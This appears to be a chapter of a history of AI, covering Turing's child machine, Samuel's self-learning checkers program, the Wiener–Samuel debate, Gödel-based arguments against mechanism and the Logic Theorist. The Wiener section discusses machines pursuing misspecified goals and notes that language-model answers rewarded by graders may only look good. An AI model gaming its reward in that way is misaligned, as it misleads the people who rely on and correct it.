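Turing wrote from experience that "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He admitted that this was largely because he calculated in a hurried, slipshod way, supposing for instance that the voltage in one place ought to be the same as in another. A critic could fairly answer that Turing was surprised by his own carelessness. His stronger reply was that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume, mistakenly, that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. If that were true, there would be no merit in working out consequences, and we could learn nothing from machines that did so.

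But a program can easily surprise people without producing an idea. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to predict its replies from studying earlier ones. In the radio talk he asked that the machine do something *interesting* as well as unanticipated by its programmers.

Turing replied to the claim that machines never do anything really new by saying that people may not either. No one can be certain that their own original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the effect of following well-known general principles. The critic therefore needs a standard of novelty that people can meet, though Turing's reply does not show that any machine meets it.

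Turing expected his critic to credit the surprise to a creative act in the mind of the person surprised. He answered that appreciating a surprise takes as much of a creative act whether it comes from a man, a book or a machine. The book is a poor example, because we credit its surprises to its author. In 1951 he said that if a program led to something interesting and unforeseen, he would be "inclined to say that the machine had originated something". Whether to share that inclination depends on how much the programmers supplied. Turing planned to have them supply as little as possible and leave the rest to teaching.

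### A child program and its teacher

Turing had told his 1947 audience that people had so far treated the machines as slaves, giving them only jobs thought out in detail, and asked whether this had to continue. "What we want," he said, "is a machine that can learn from experience", and he thought it could do so by altering its own instructions. Gonçalves finds no mention of machine learning in Turing's writings before November 1946, when a newspaper interviewed him alongside Hartree, and infers that Hartree's criticism helped lead him to the idea. The dates are consistent with this, but at about the same time Turing wrote to the psychiatrist Ross Ashby, saying that he wanted to go beyond reflexes, so he may have had the idea already.

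The last section of the 1950 paper, about a quarter of its length, sets out the plan. Turing began by comparing a machine to an atomic pile. An idea put into the machine may die away, like the disturbance a neutron causes in a pile below the critical size. In a large enough pile, the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought that most human minds are subcritical, producing on average less than one idea for each they receive, but that a few will build a whole theory from one suggestion. He asked whether a machine could do the same. He admitted that the analogy was not an argument and called it a recitation "tending to produce belief".

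Turing proposed writing a program for a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the program could be short. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He thought it should be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a change that might fix it.

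Turing defined reward and punishment without mentioning feelings. A punishment signal makes the machine less likely to repeat what it has just done, and a reward signal makes it more likely. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

He saw that rewards and punishments could be only part of the teaching, because each one carries so little information. He imagined a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. Its first line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", contains 33 letters and spaces. If each could be any of 27 characters, there are 27^33 possible lines, and even a perfect guesser would need about 157 yes-or-no answers to find the right one. (A child who knew some English would need fewer, but would still feel very sore by the end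 of the poem.)

So the teacher also needs what Turing called "unemotional" channels for giving orders in a symbolic language. Suppose the machine has stored two facts: everything the teacher says is true, and the teacher says "Do your homework now". From these it infers "Do your homework now". Its builders made it act on any order it classes as well established, so it starts its homework. Other orders would govern which rule of inference the machine tries first. Turing thought that these choices separate a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one, and that the machine might work some of them out for itself.

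Turing asked how learning could change a machine's rules if those rules describe completely how it will react. He answered that the rules that change are less sweeping ones, which hold only temporarily. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because it stays in force while Congress changes the laws under it.

Turing wrote that the teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil. In ordinary computing, the user tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. A teacher cannot do this, so Turing thought Lovelace's phrase about what "we know how to order" looked strange. But the teacher's ignorance of the machinery does not guarantee that the result is the machine's own. Turing made this point in another 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, when he warned about cheating. Choosing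 lessons to force a planned result is a slower way of programming the machine, and the credit belongs to whoever planned the lessons.

### How the checkers program played

Turing's child machine never got far, but by 1955 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM who worked on machine learning in his spare time, had a program that improved at checkers (draughts in Britain). IBM showed it on television on 24 February 1956. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that in eight or ten hours of machine time a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it.

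No computer can play checkers by trying every line of play. Samuel put the number of choices at about 10^40, which would take 10^21 centuries to explore at three every billionth of a second. His program usually looked ahead at least three moves, went further when a capture was pending, and never went beyond twenty. It scored each position where it stopped and worked backwards, assuming that the machine would always choose the highest score and its opponent the lowest. Suppose the machine has two possible moves. After the first, the opponent's replies lead to scores of +9 or −4; after the second, to +3 or +2. The opponent would choose −4 after the first move and +2 after the second, so the machine plays the second. The current position also gets a score of +2, which Samuel called its backed-up score.

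To score a position, the program measured several features of the board, multiplied each by a weight, and added up the results. Samuel fixed the most important feature, the advantage in pieces, with a king counting for one and a half ordinary men. He also listed 38 other features, such as how freely each side could move. The program used sixteen of these at a time, and learned which ones to use, how much weight to give each, and whether each was good or bad to have.

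### How it learned

The further ahead the program looks, the less the quality of its scoring formula matters. Samuel used this to make the program correct itself. It stored the formula's score for a position, waited until its next turn, and compared that score with the backed-up score of the new position. He called the difference delta. A positive delta meant that things had turned out better than the formula had indicated, so the features that had counted in the machine's favour should count for more and those that had counted against it for less. A negative delta meant the reverse.

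The program adjusted the weights indirectly, through a correlation between −1 and +1 that it kept for each feature. The correlation recorded how well the feature's sign had agreed with the sign of delta. Early in a run, each agreement moved it one sixteenth of the way towards +1, and each disagreement moved it one sixteenth of the way towards −1. The feature with the largest correlation got a fixed maximum weight, and the others got weights smaller by powers of two. A feature got half the maximum weight if the largest correlation was less than twice its own, and a quarter if the largest was at least twice but less than three times its own.

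Take a formula with two adjustable features and a maximum weight of 8, in a position where both sides have the same pieces. (The numbers are invented, but the rules are Samuel's.)

| Feature | Value in the position | Correlation before | Correlation after | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | −1 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 8 | 8 |
| Control of the centre | +3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 |

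With the old weights, the position scores 8 × (−1) + 2 × 3 = −2. At the machine's next turn the search returns +6, so delta is 6 − (−2) = +8. Control of the centre had a positive value, the same sign as delta, so its correlation rises by a sixteenth of the distance from 0.20 to 1. Mobility had a negative value, so its correlation falls by a sixteenth of the distance from 0.40 to −1. Mobility's correlation was twice that of control of the centre and is now only 1.25 times as large, so the weight on control of the centre doubles from 2 to 4. The new formula would have scored the original position at −8 + 12 = +4, much closer to the search's +6.

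Samuel noted a flaw in this reasoning in a footnote. A formula that only counted the squares on the checkerboard would make earlier and later scores agree perfectly, because the number never changes, but it would be useless for playing. The fixed term for pieces prevents this by tying the score to the game, and it also sets the program's goal. Samuel wrote that if he had reversed the term's sign, the program would have learned to play better and better give-away checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces.

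For practice the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its formula after every move, while Beta kept the same formula for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program set the weight of the leading feature in Alpha's formula to zero, forcing a large change in case small adjustments were no longer improving it.

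In a first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. People who played it at first found its play extremely poor but later called it "a better-than-average player". Its learning was erratic, though. An opponent's bad moves distorted its learning, and it tended to credit the position just before a spectacular move when the groundwork several moves earlier deserved it. Samuel revised the method, and in the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. He warned that the two sets of figures were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's formula during some of the games.

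Samuel gave the program its orders, but it found weights that he had not known in advance. At least twenty different features held the top weight at some point in the first series, and two returned to the top with their signs reversed. The program could not invent a feature, however. Samuel said that he would have liked it to, but that nobody had found a satisfactory way. He therefore deserves the credit for the concepts, though the program deserves some credit for discovering how much they mattered. Critics like Jefferson, who wanted a machine to create concepts of its own, still had no reason to concede.

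### The game against Nealey

In 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut, and the newspapers treated it as a victory over a master. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints a much less flattering account from a 1997 book by Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote Chinook, a far stronger checkers program. IBM had described Nealey as a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players, but he didn't win the Connecticut title until 1966, and Schaeffer says no recognised master had ever won it.

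The game was poor. Schaeffer checked it with Chinook and found that it was a draw until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he moved the last man guarding his back row and gave Samuel's program a free king. Nine moves later the program made a bad mistake that would have let Nealey draw, but he immediately missed the chance. Nealey wrote afterwards that the machine had "played a perfect ending without one misstep". People remembered his praise, although it was mistaken.

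Nealey won the rematch, played by post the following year, with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship, Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, and lost all eight. Samuel conceded in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that the program was "still unable to outplay checker masters". Even so, the belief that he had solved checkers persisted. In 1992, when a Canadian funding agency turned down Schaeffer's checkers project, an official asked him, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

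Samuel was later quite critical of his own method. In an unfinished epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), he called the program's improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign that the procedure had any essential merit. He now wanted to have masters explain why bad moves are bad, and to store their answers in the computer.

The Nealey game matters less to Lovelace's objection than its fame suggests, because a program only has to beat its author, not a master, to show that it can do more than its author knew how to tell it.

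### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had already drawn that conclusion. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the popular view that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He held that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and his main evidence was the checkers program. It could beat the man who programmed it, and its opponents found it original both in its tactics and in how it weighted its strategy.

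Wiener granted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually, but his main worry was that they might do so too late, as when a driver sees the wall only after the car has hit it. He also worried about the goals people give machines. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it. A machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of national survival. If we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, he wrote, we had better be sure that the purpose we give it is the one we really desire, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

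Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* describes how the press presented Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who had predicted that machines would take control of mankind. Samuel replied in *Science* that September, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces a passage from his reply. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote. It has no will, and apart from the odd malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He said that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human beings are as mechanical as the machine.

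Samuel's claim is odd, because his own program had found weights that he could not have given it. The claim is true if "put in" covers every consequence of what the programmer wrote, but that reading relies on the fallacy Turing had described in 1950, of treating consequences as if someone already knew them. Marvin Minsky, another MIT researcher, put the matter better that October in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that a computer does "in a sense, only what it is told to do", but we can tell it to search for a solution that we do not have.

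Samuel's argument about purposes was stronger. His program played to win because he had fixed the sign of one term, and reversing that sign would have made it play to lose. Wiener wrote that such machines escape "completely effective control", but Samuel could read the leading weights at intervals and restore an earlier version when learning went wrong. He could therefore control the program even if it could beat him at checkers.

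Yet Wiener's warning applies even to a machine without a will. The owner of the bottle factory got exactly what he had asked for, and the heap of unsaleable bottles followed from his instruction by rules he had approved. Samuel's account of where a machine's intentions come from therefore does not reduce the danger. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, contrasted Wiener's later, "almost paranoid" fears with a sensible 1952 paper in which Wiener had traced the danger of machines to "our own stupidities and shortcomings". But the bottle factory illustrates the same danger that the 1952 paper described.

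Later game programs have strengthened Wiener's case about ability. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls being taught as a student that computers could never do something new because they are deterministic. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo, which had trained partly by playing against itself, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one, with moves that surprised commentators, some of whom called them creative. Human players now study its games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games, and its goal was defined by the result of each game instead of by a hand-made term like Samuel's piece count. The people who built these programs could not have played such moves, but they did choose the goal, and on that point Samuel's account still holds.

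Language models fit his account less well. Developers train a model to predict text and then usually reward the answers that people or automatic graders prefer. (As in Turing's "Casabianca" example, a model learns far more from a page of text than from a single reward, though this does not show that anyone took the idea from him.) The developers specify how training adjusts the weights, but nobody specifies what the model will seem to want in a given conversation. Developers also face Wiener's problem, because an answer that earns a good mark may only look good.

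On novelty, though, Samuel's slogan is a stronger objection to a language model than to AlphaGo Zero. The language model is trained on an enormous amount of text, most of which its developers did not write. When the model produces an idea that surprises them, the idea may come from a page none of them has read, so anyone who wants to credit the model with the idea has to check the training text as well as the program.

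## The argument from Gödel's theorem

The mathematical objection, another of the nine that Turing considered, starts from theorems, whereas Lovelace's was a judgment about what one machine could do. In the 1930s logicians proved that every machine of a certain kind must fail at some task. Several people have since argued that a mind does not fail at that task, so it cannot be such a machine. Nobody disputes the theorems, but people do dispute the step from them to minds, which depends on an assumption that is easy to miss.

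### Judge and Contrary

Turing preferred his own theorem to Kurt Gödel's more famous one because his refers directly to machines. It concerns questions that consist of a description of a machine followed by "Will this machine ever answer 'Yes' to any question?" A program can imitate the machine described and report any "Yes" it gives. But a machine that has not answered "Yes" after a year may still do so later, so waiting never justifies the answer "No".

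Suppose somebody has nevertheless written a program, Judge, that gets all these questions right. We could then use Judge as part of a second program, Contrary, which works as follows.

1. Contrary receives the description of some machine.
2. It asks Judge whether that machine, on receiving its own description, will ever answer "Yes".
3. If Judge replies "No", Contrary answers "Yes". If Judge replies "Yes", Contrary answers "No" and stops.

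Now give Contrary its own description. Judge has to predict what Contrary will do in exactly this situation.

| Judge's reply | What Contrary does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | Answers "No" and stops | Judge is wrong |
| "No" | Answers "Yes" | Judge is wrong |
| No reply, ever | Waits for ever | Judge has failed to answer |

So Judge does not get every question right. The argument assumes nothing about how Judge works, so it applies to every program. Improving Judge does not avoid the problem, because the improved version will have its own Contrary.

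The theorem is about machines with unlimited storage. A machine with a fixed store and no further input must eventually either produce an answer or return to an earlier state and repeat itself for ever. A larger machine could detect which happens, but for a computer the size of the Manchester one this might take 2^165,000 steps.

A person seems able to do what Judge cannot. If you know that Judge never gives a wrong answer, you can see from the table that it will give no answer, so Contrary will wait for ever and the right answer is "No". This doesn't show much, since a program that says "No" to everything also gets this question right. You also have to be right about Judge. If it mistakenly replies "No", Contrary answers "Yes", and you are wrong too.

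### From machines to formal systems

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a machine could check any proof. According to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, any consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove.

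Gödel assigned a number to every formula and every proof. "This is a proof of that formula" then becomes an arithmetical relation between two numbers, and a system F with enough arithmetic can make statements about its own proofs. Gödel constructed a sentence, G, which states that no number is the number of a proof of G in F. Suppose that F proves G. The proof has a number, and F can verify by calculation that it is the number of a proof of G. F therefore also proves the opposite of G, and is inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and since that is what G states, G is true. (To show that F cannot disprove G either, Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency, which J. B. Rosser later removed by using a different sentence.)

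The reasoning in the last paragraph is arithmetic about proofs, so it can be carried out in F. F therefore proves "If F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which is impossible if F is consistent. This gives Gödel's second theorem, which states that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

These results apply to machines because machines and formal systems correspond to each other, as Benacerraf explains in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (2003, first published in 1967). For every formal system, there is a machine that prints all its theorems and nothing else. The machine can go through every string of symbols in turn, check whether the string is a proof, and print the last line if it is. Conversely, for every theorem-proving machine, there is a formal system whose theorems are exactly the sentences the machine prints.

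### Turing's reply

Turing's "short answer" to the objection was that we have a proof of the limits of any particular machine, but only an assertion, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits.

Turing did not think this settled the matter. When a machine gives a definite answer to its critical question, we know the answer is wrong, and we feel superior. He thought the feeling was genuine but that we should not make much of it, because we often give wrong answers ourselves. Each time, we have also beaten only one machine: "There would be no question of triumphing simultaneously over *all* machines." Some people might be cleverer than a given machine, but other machines might be cleverer again.

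### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, thought that the theorem refutes mechanism, the view that minds can be explained as machines. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A machine has a definite number of rules and starting assumptions, so the arithmetical sentences it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. A machine that models a mind must be able to do simple arithmetic, and it must be consistent.
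3. By Gödel's theorem, F does not prove its Gödel sentence G, so the machine cannot produce G as true.
4. We can see that G is true.
5. So a mind can do something that this machine cannot, and the machine is not an adequate model of it.
6. The same goes for any other machine, so the mind is not a machine.

In the retrospect *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003), Lucas explained why he had used Gödel's theorem instead of Turing's, which is easier to prove. Gödel's theorem gave him "something more" because it raises the question of truth.

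Lucas replied to Turing that his question was whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior, and that even one trivial difference settles it. He also does not have to beat all machines at once. A mechanist has to name one machine that can do everything a mind can, and Lucas only has to find a flaw in that one. If the mechanist repairs it by adding G as an axiom, the result is a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. The mechanist might instead add a rule that produces Gödel sentences without end, which Lucas called a "Goedelizing operator". But the rule is then part of the machine, and the enlarged machine has a Gödel sentence that the rule does not produce.

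This is a good answer to Turing's remark about triumphing over all machines. If a mind could outdo each machine that anybody named, it would not be any of them, even if some other machine could answer a question that the first could not. Turing's short answer is harder to rebut because it challenges premise 4.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would rule out less than Lucas's title suggests. Lucas took up Turing's comparison with an atomic pile and granted that a complicated enough machine might begin to have a mind of its own. But he said it would then "cease to be a machine, within the meaning of the act", since nobody could explain it as the sum of its parts. So engineers might still build a mind out of valves and relays, and Lucas would object only to calling it a machine.

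### What the human has to know

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had attacked this kind of argument before Lucas's paper came out. He called a similar passage in a popular book by Ernest Nagel and James Newman a "misapplication of Gödel's theorem, pure and simple" (quoted in Krajewski 2020, *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*).

Gödel's proof establishes only that "If F is consistent, then G". F can prove that sentence too, so the proof alone gives the person no advantage over the machine. The person gains one only by knowing that F is consistent, and premise 4 assumes that the person knows this.

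People have been wrong about whether a system is consistent. Gottlob Frege developed a system of logic for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, which states that it has no proof in the system. Frege's Gödel sentence is therefore false, but a reader who trusted Frege and followed Lucas's instructions would have concluded that it was true.

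In other cases people do not know whether a system is consistent. Krajewski's example in 2020 was New Foundations, a set theory that W. V. Quine had proposed in 1937 and that nobody had yet shown to be either consistent or inconsistent. Randall Holmes and Sky Wilshaw have since proved it consistent, in a long proof that they finished checking by computer in 2024. For almost ninety years, logicians could not tell that the system's Gödel sentence was true, even though they were reasoning from outside the system.

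Lucas knew that his argument required human minds to be consistent. Putnam had suggested to him in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem would not apply. Lucas replied that our contradictions "are mistakes rather than set policies". He said that we give them up when we notice them, and that we do not infer every statement from them, as a machine using ordinary logic could. He also thought that we may properly assert our own consistency on informal grounds, and that we must assume it to think at all.

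This is a fair description of people, and it gives us reason to hope that our beliefs about arithmetic are consistent. But an assumption we need in order to think may still be false. Informal confidence is also not obviously beyond a machine. Benacerraf imagines a machine called Maud, who proves "If Maud is consistent, then G" and comes to believe G on that basis, without counting her belief as a proof. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out. One could object that no machine believes anything, but that objection doesn't depend on the theorem.

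Lucas (1968), in *Satan stultified*, replied to Benacerraf that the argument is "a schema of disproof", which applies only when a mechanist makes a specific claim. Suppose a mechanist tells Lucas, "You are machine F, and F is consistent." Lucas can use this information to conclude that G is true. But if the mechanist tells the machine the same thing, it can combine this with the conditional sentence it has already proved and conclude G as well. Lucas would say that the new information has turned it into a different machine. If so, the same information has turned Lucas into a different reasoner, and neither has an advantage over the other.

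### A machine that cannot recognise itself

Benacerraf wanted to find out what does follow from Gödel's theorems, so he restated the argument more exactly. He took "prove" in a sense in which people prove only truths, as Lucas needs, and considered three assumptions about a machine W:

- I can prove that W has the basic axioms of arithmetic among its theorems.
- I can prove that everything W proves is something I can prove.
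- W can prove everything I can, together with whatever follows from it by logic.

Since I prove only truths, my theorems are consistent, and I have just proved that they are. By the second assumption, I can then prove that W is consistent. I need the first assumption to put this in the arithmetical form that Gödel's theorem is about. By the third assumption, W can prove this too. But a machine that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, and by the second assumption I can prove its contradictions too. So at least one of the assumptions is false.

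Lucas would reject the third and conclude that he can prove more than any machine. But the contradiction also disappears if one of the others is false. I might be a machine whose program is so complicated that I could not recognise it as mine, even with the listing in front of me. Benacerraf concluded that if he is a machine, then by nature he cannot follow the ancient instruction to "know thyself".

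Gödel had reached a similar position in a 1951 lecture, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*. He thought his theorem implied that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even in pure mathematics, or there are absolutely unsolvable problems about whether particular equations have whole-number solutions. The second must hold if the first is false. If a consistent machine produced exactly the arithmetic that people could ever prove, its Gödel sentence would be true, but no person could ever prove it. That sentence is equivalent to the statement that a certain equation has no whole-number solution.

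Lucas thought it clear that Gödel believed the first alternative. Even if Gödel did, he did not claim to have derived it from the theorem. In 1972 he told the logician Hao Wang that, as far as anyone had proved, a machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist and might even "be empirically discoverable", but that nobody could prove it was equivalent.

That is a little weaker than the conclusion of Emil Post, an American logician who said he had thought of the anti-mechanist argument in the 1920s. Post decided in 1941 that the argument shows only that man "cannot construct a machine which can do all the thinking he can", and that man might still be a machine. But people can construct things without being able to prove what they have constructed. If somebody trained a machine of the kind Turing wanted and it equalled human mathematicians, its builders could discover this only by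 trying it out.

### Penrose's two versions

Roger Penrose, a mathematician and physicist at Oxford, revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), this time using Turing's theorem. Suppose mathematicians follow some program like Judge to decide which machines will never answer, and they know this program never errs. They would then know the right answer about its Contrary, which the program cannot give. So mathematicians are not following any program they know to be free of error.

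That much is correct, but mathematicians might still follow a program without knowing that it is free of error. A program that reproduced a mathematician's abilities might be millions of lines long, and nobody could tell by reading it that everything it proved would be true.

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to do without inspecting the program at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows a summary of this version by the philosopher David Chalmers:

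1. Suppose that a formal system F captures my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that I am sound, meaning that I prove only truths. So if I am F, F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added statement that I am F.
3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. But F′, being sound, cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. On the supposition in step 1, F′ now describes my reasoning, so it both can and cannot establish that sentence. The supposition is false.

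This argument is cleverer than Lucas's, because my knowledge that F is sound comes from my knowledge of myself. Chalmers thought step 2 was the weak point, and argued that the claim to know one's own soundness leads to a contradiction even without step 1.

In 1962 C. H. Whiteley asked readers to consider the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everybody else can see that it is true if Lucas is consistent, but nobody concludes that they have a superior kind of mind. A similar sentence, "I will never prove this sentence," leads to a contradiction for a woman who is certain that she proves only truths, even if nobody assumes that she is a machine. If she proved the sentence, it would be false, so she concludes from her certainty that she will never prove it. But that conclusion is the sentence itself, so she has just proved it.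 The contradiction in Penrose's argument may therefore come from step 2, in which case it gives us no reason to reject step 1.

A simpler objection is that mathematicians are not sound. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, pointed to Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that his argument concerns only what they regard as "unassailably" true. McDermott found this too vague. Penrose's reply would be stronger if mathematicians could tell in advance which results they would never have to withdraw, but Kempe's readers could not tell that his proof was flawed.

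Penrose went on to argue that consciousness depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate, perhaps quantum effects in tiny structures inside nerve cells. Chalmers and McDermott both observed that a reader who rejects the argument from Gödel has little reason to accept this further theory.

### Machines that may be wrong

The theorems do show that a machine that never gives a wrong answer to one of Turing's questions must leave some of them unanswered. Turing told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that a machine could not be intelligent if people expected it to be infallible, but that the theorems left open how much intelligence a fallible machine might show.

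Take a program called Reviser, which at first answers "No" to every question of the form "Will this machine ever answer 'Yes'?" It then imitates the machine in question, and changes its answer to "Yes" if the machine says "Yes". Reviser eventually settles on the right answer every time and never changes its mind more than once. Contrary cannot defeat it. If Contrary acts on Reviser's first "No" and answers "Yes", Reviser changes its own answer and is right. The drawback is that Reviser can never announce that a "No" is final. (E. Mark Gold later used the same idea of settling on an answer to define what it is to learn a language.)

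Lucas claimed that "a fallible but self-correcting machine would still be subject to Goedel's results". This is true of a machine that marks some of its answers as final and is never wrong about those, because the marked answers come from a Judge, which has its own Contrary. But it is not true of Reviser, which has no infallible way to mark answers as final. Mathematicians seem to have none either, since their published proofs sometimes turn out to be wrong.

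Several recent papers apply the theorems to language models, and the same test can be applied to their arguments. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025), whose title refers to "good old-fashioned AI" built from explicit rules, argues that the models share the limits of every computable system. Its example is a model that confidently states whether a piece of code will ever stop running. No model can answer all such questions correctly, but neither can any rule-based program, and nobody has shown that a person could. The theorem does not favour one of these over another. They may differ in how often they go wrong and how easily someone can find the mistake.

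Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies even less well to language models, because it is about consistent systems, and a language model may affirm a statement in one conversation and deny it in the next. The theorem does not rule out any output from such a model, including a Gödel sentence. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by freezing the model at one moment and making it always choose the most likely next word, so that each context gives exactly one output. This makes the model predictable but not consistent, because rewording a question can still produce the opposite claim.

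Other papers are more careful. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) derives limits from related theorems but states that it does not try to separate AI from human reasoning. The example of Judge shows why this caution is right, because a person who trusts an accurate system can answer a question that the system cannot, but only because the trust supplies a premise. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), which is about models' false statements, compares its results with Gödel's only as "a historical analogy" and denies that they follow from his.

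*Provability of Consistency* (2026) criticizes Lucas and Penrose from the opposite direction. It argues that the sentence in Gödel's second theorem is stronger than consistency requires, and that arithmetic can verify in another way that its actual derivations are free of contradiction. If so, Lucas was wrong to think that machines cannot establish their own consistency. The machine still cannot prove its Gödel sentence, however, so premise 3 still stands. A system's proof of its own consistency is also weak evidence that it is consistent, because an inconsistent system can prove the same thing.

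In practice, people can use a language model for mathematics without knowing that it is consistent, provided they can find the errors in what it writes, as Heawood found the one in Kempe's proof.

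## Machine proofs: the Logic Theorist and its successors

Gödel's theorem does not stop a machine from proving ordinary theorems, and in 1956 a program called the Logic Theorist began proving some. Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, wrote it with Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. The theorems came from *Principia Mathematica*, the book in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. Newell and Simon soon claimed that machines could create as well as calculate. The program had proved only theorems people already knew, so a critic could object to this claim. The objection no longer applies to machines in general, because in 2026 AI systems proved several of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

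### Searching backwards

Finding a proof is harder than checking one, because many lines could come next at each step. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) describes a program that started from the theorem to be proved and worked back towards an axiom or a theorem already proved.

The Logic Theorist had three main methods. In substitution, it looked for a known formula whose letters could be replaced with other expressions to produce the goal. In detachment, it looked for a known formula "A implies B" in which B matched the goal, which left only A to prove. In chaining, it worked on goals of the form "A implies C". If it knew that B implies C, it could try to prove that A implies B, and if it knew that A implies B, it could try to prove that B implies C. It added whatever remained to be proved to a list of new problems and tried the same methods on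 those. It also used heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search without guaranteeing a solution, such as skipping formulas that looked too unlike the goal.

Given the axioms and theorem 2.03, which is "(A implies not-B) implies (B implies not-A)", the program can prove theorem 2.12, "p implies not-not-p", by using each method once.

| Problem | Method | Known formula | Still to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
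| p implies not-not-p | Detachment | Theorem 2.03, with not-p for A and p for B | not-p implies not-p |
| not-p implies not-p | Chaining | The axiom "(A or A) implies A", with not-p for A | not-p implies (not-p or not-p) |
| not-p implies (not-p or not-p) | Substitution | The axiom "B implies (A or B)", with not-p for both letters | Nothing |

Read from the bottom up, the table is an ordinary proof.

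Newell and colleagues used this theorem to test how much the program depended on earlier results. With only the axioms, the program failed to prove it. When they added theorem 2.03, it found a three-step proof in fifteen minutes. With all the earlier theorems stored, it needed one step and about ten seconds. That step was to substitute not-p for p in theorem 2.11, "p or not-p", which gives "not-p or not-not-p". Because *Principia* defines "A implies B" as "not-A or B", this is the same as "p implies not-not-p".

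In the main experiment, the program attempted the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter in order, saving each proved theorem for later use. It proved 38. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, and a few took between 15 and 45 minutes.

### A new proof and a letter to Russell

The program also found a new proof of theorem 2.85, which states that if "p or q" implies "p or r", then either p is true or q implies r. Pratt (2011), in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*, counts six rather obscure steps in Whitehead and Russell's proof. The theorem is easy to verify by considering two cases. If p is true, so is the conclusion, and if p is false, the condition and the conclusion both reduce to "q implies r". But Whitehead and Russell had to reason from their axioms, without appealing to cases of truth and falsehood, and the program improved on their proof under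 the same restriction.

Newell, Shaw and Simon submitted the proof to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which rejected it. In one account, the journal would not publish a proof with a computer program as co-author. In another, the editor thought a new proof of so elementary a theorem was not worth printing, and apparently did not notice that one author was a program. Pratt could not confirm the second account in the book that Wikipedia cites for it, and was still asking for the editor's exact reason in 2011. Pratt thought the theorem too trivial to interest professional logicians much, which makes the duller explanation at least plausible. (Pratt also corrects a common mistake about the program. An elegant proof about isosceles triangles, which some web pages credit to the Logic Theorist, belongs to Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, and Pappus had noticed the argument in antiquity.)

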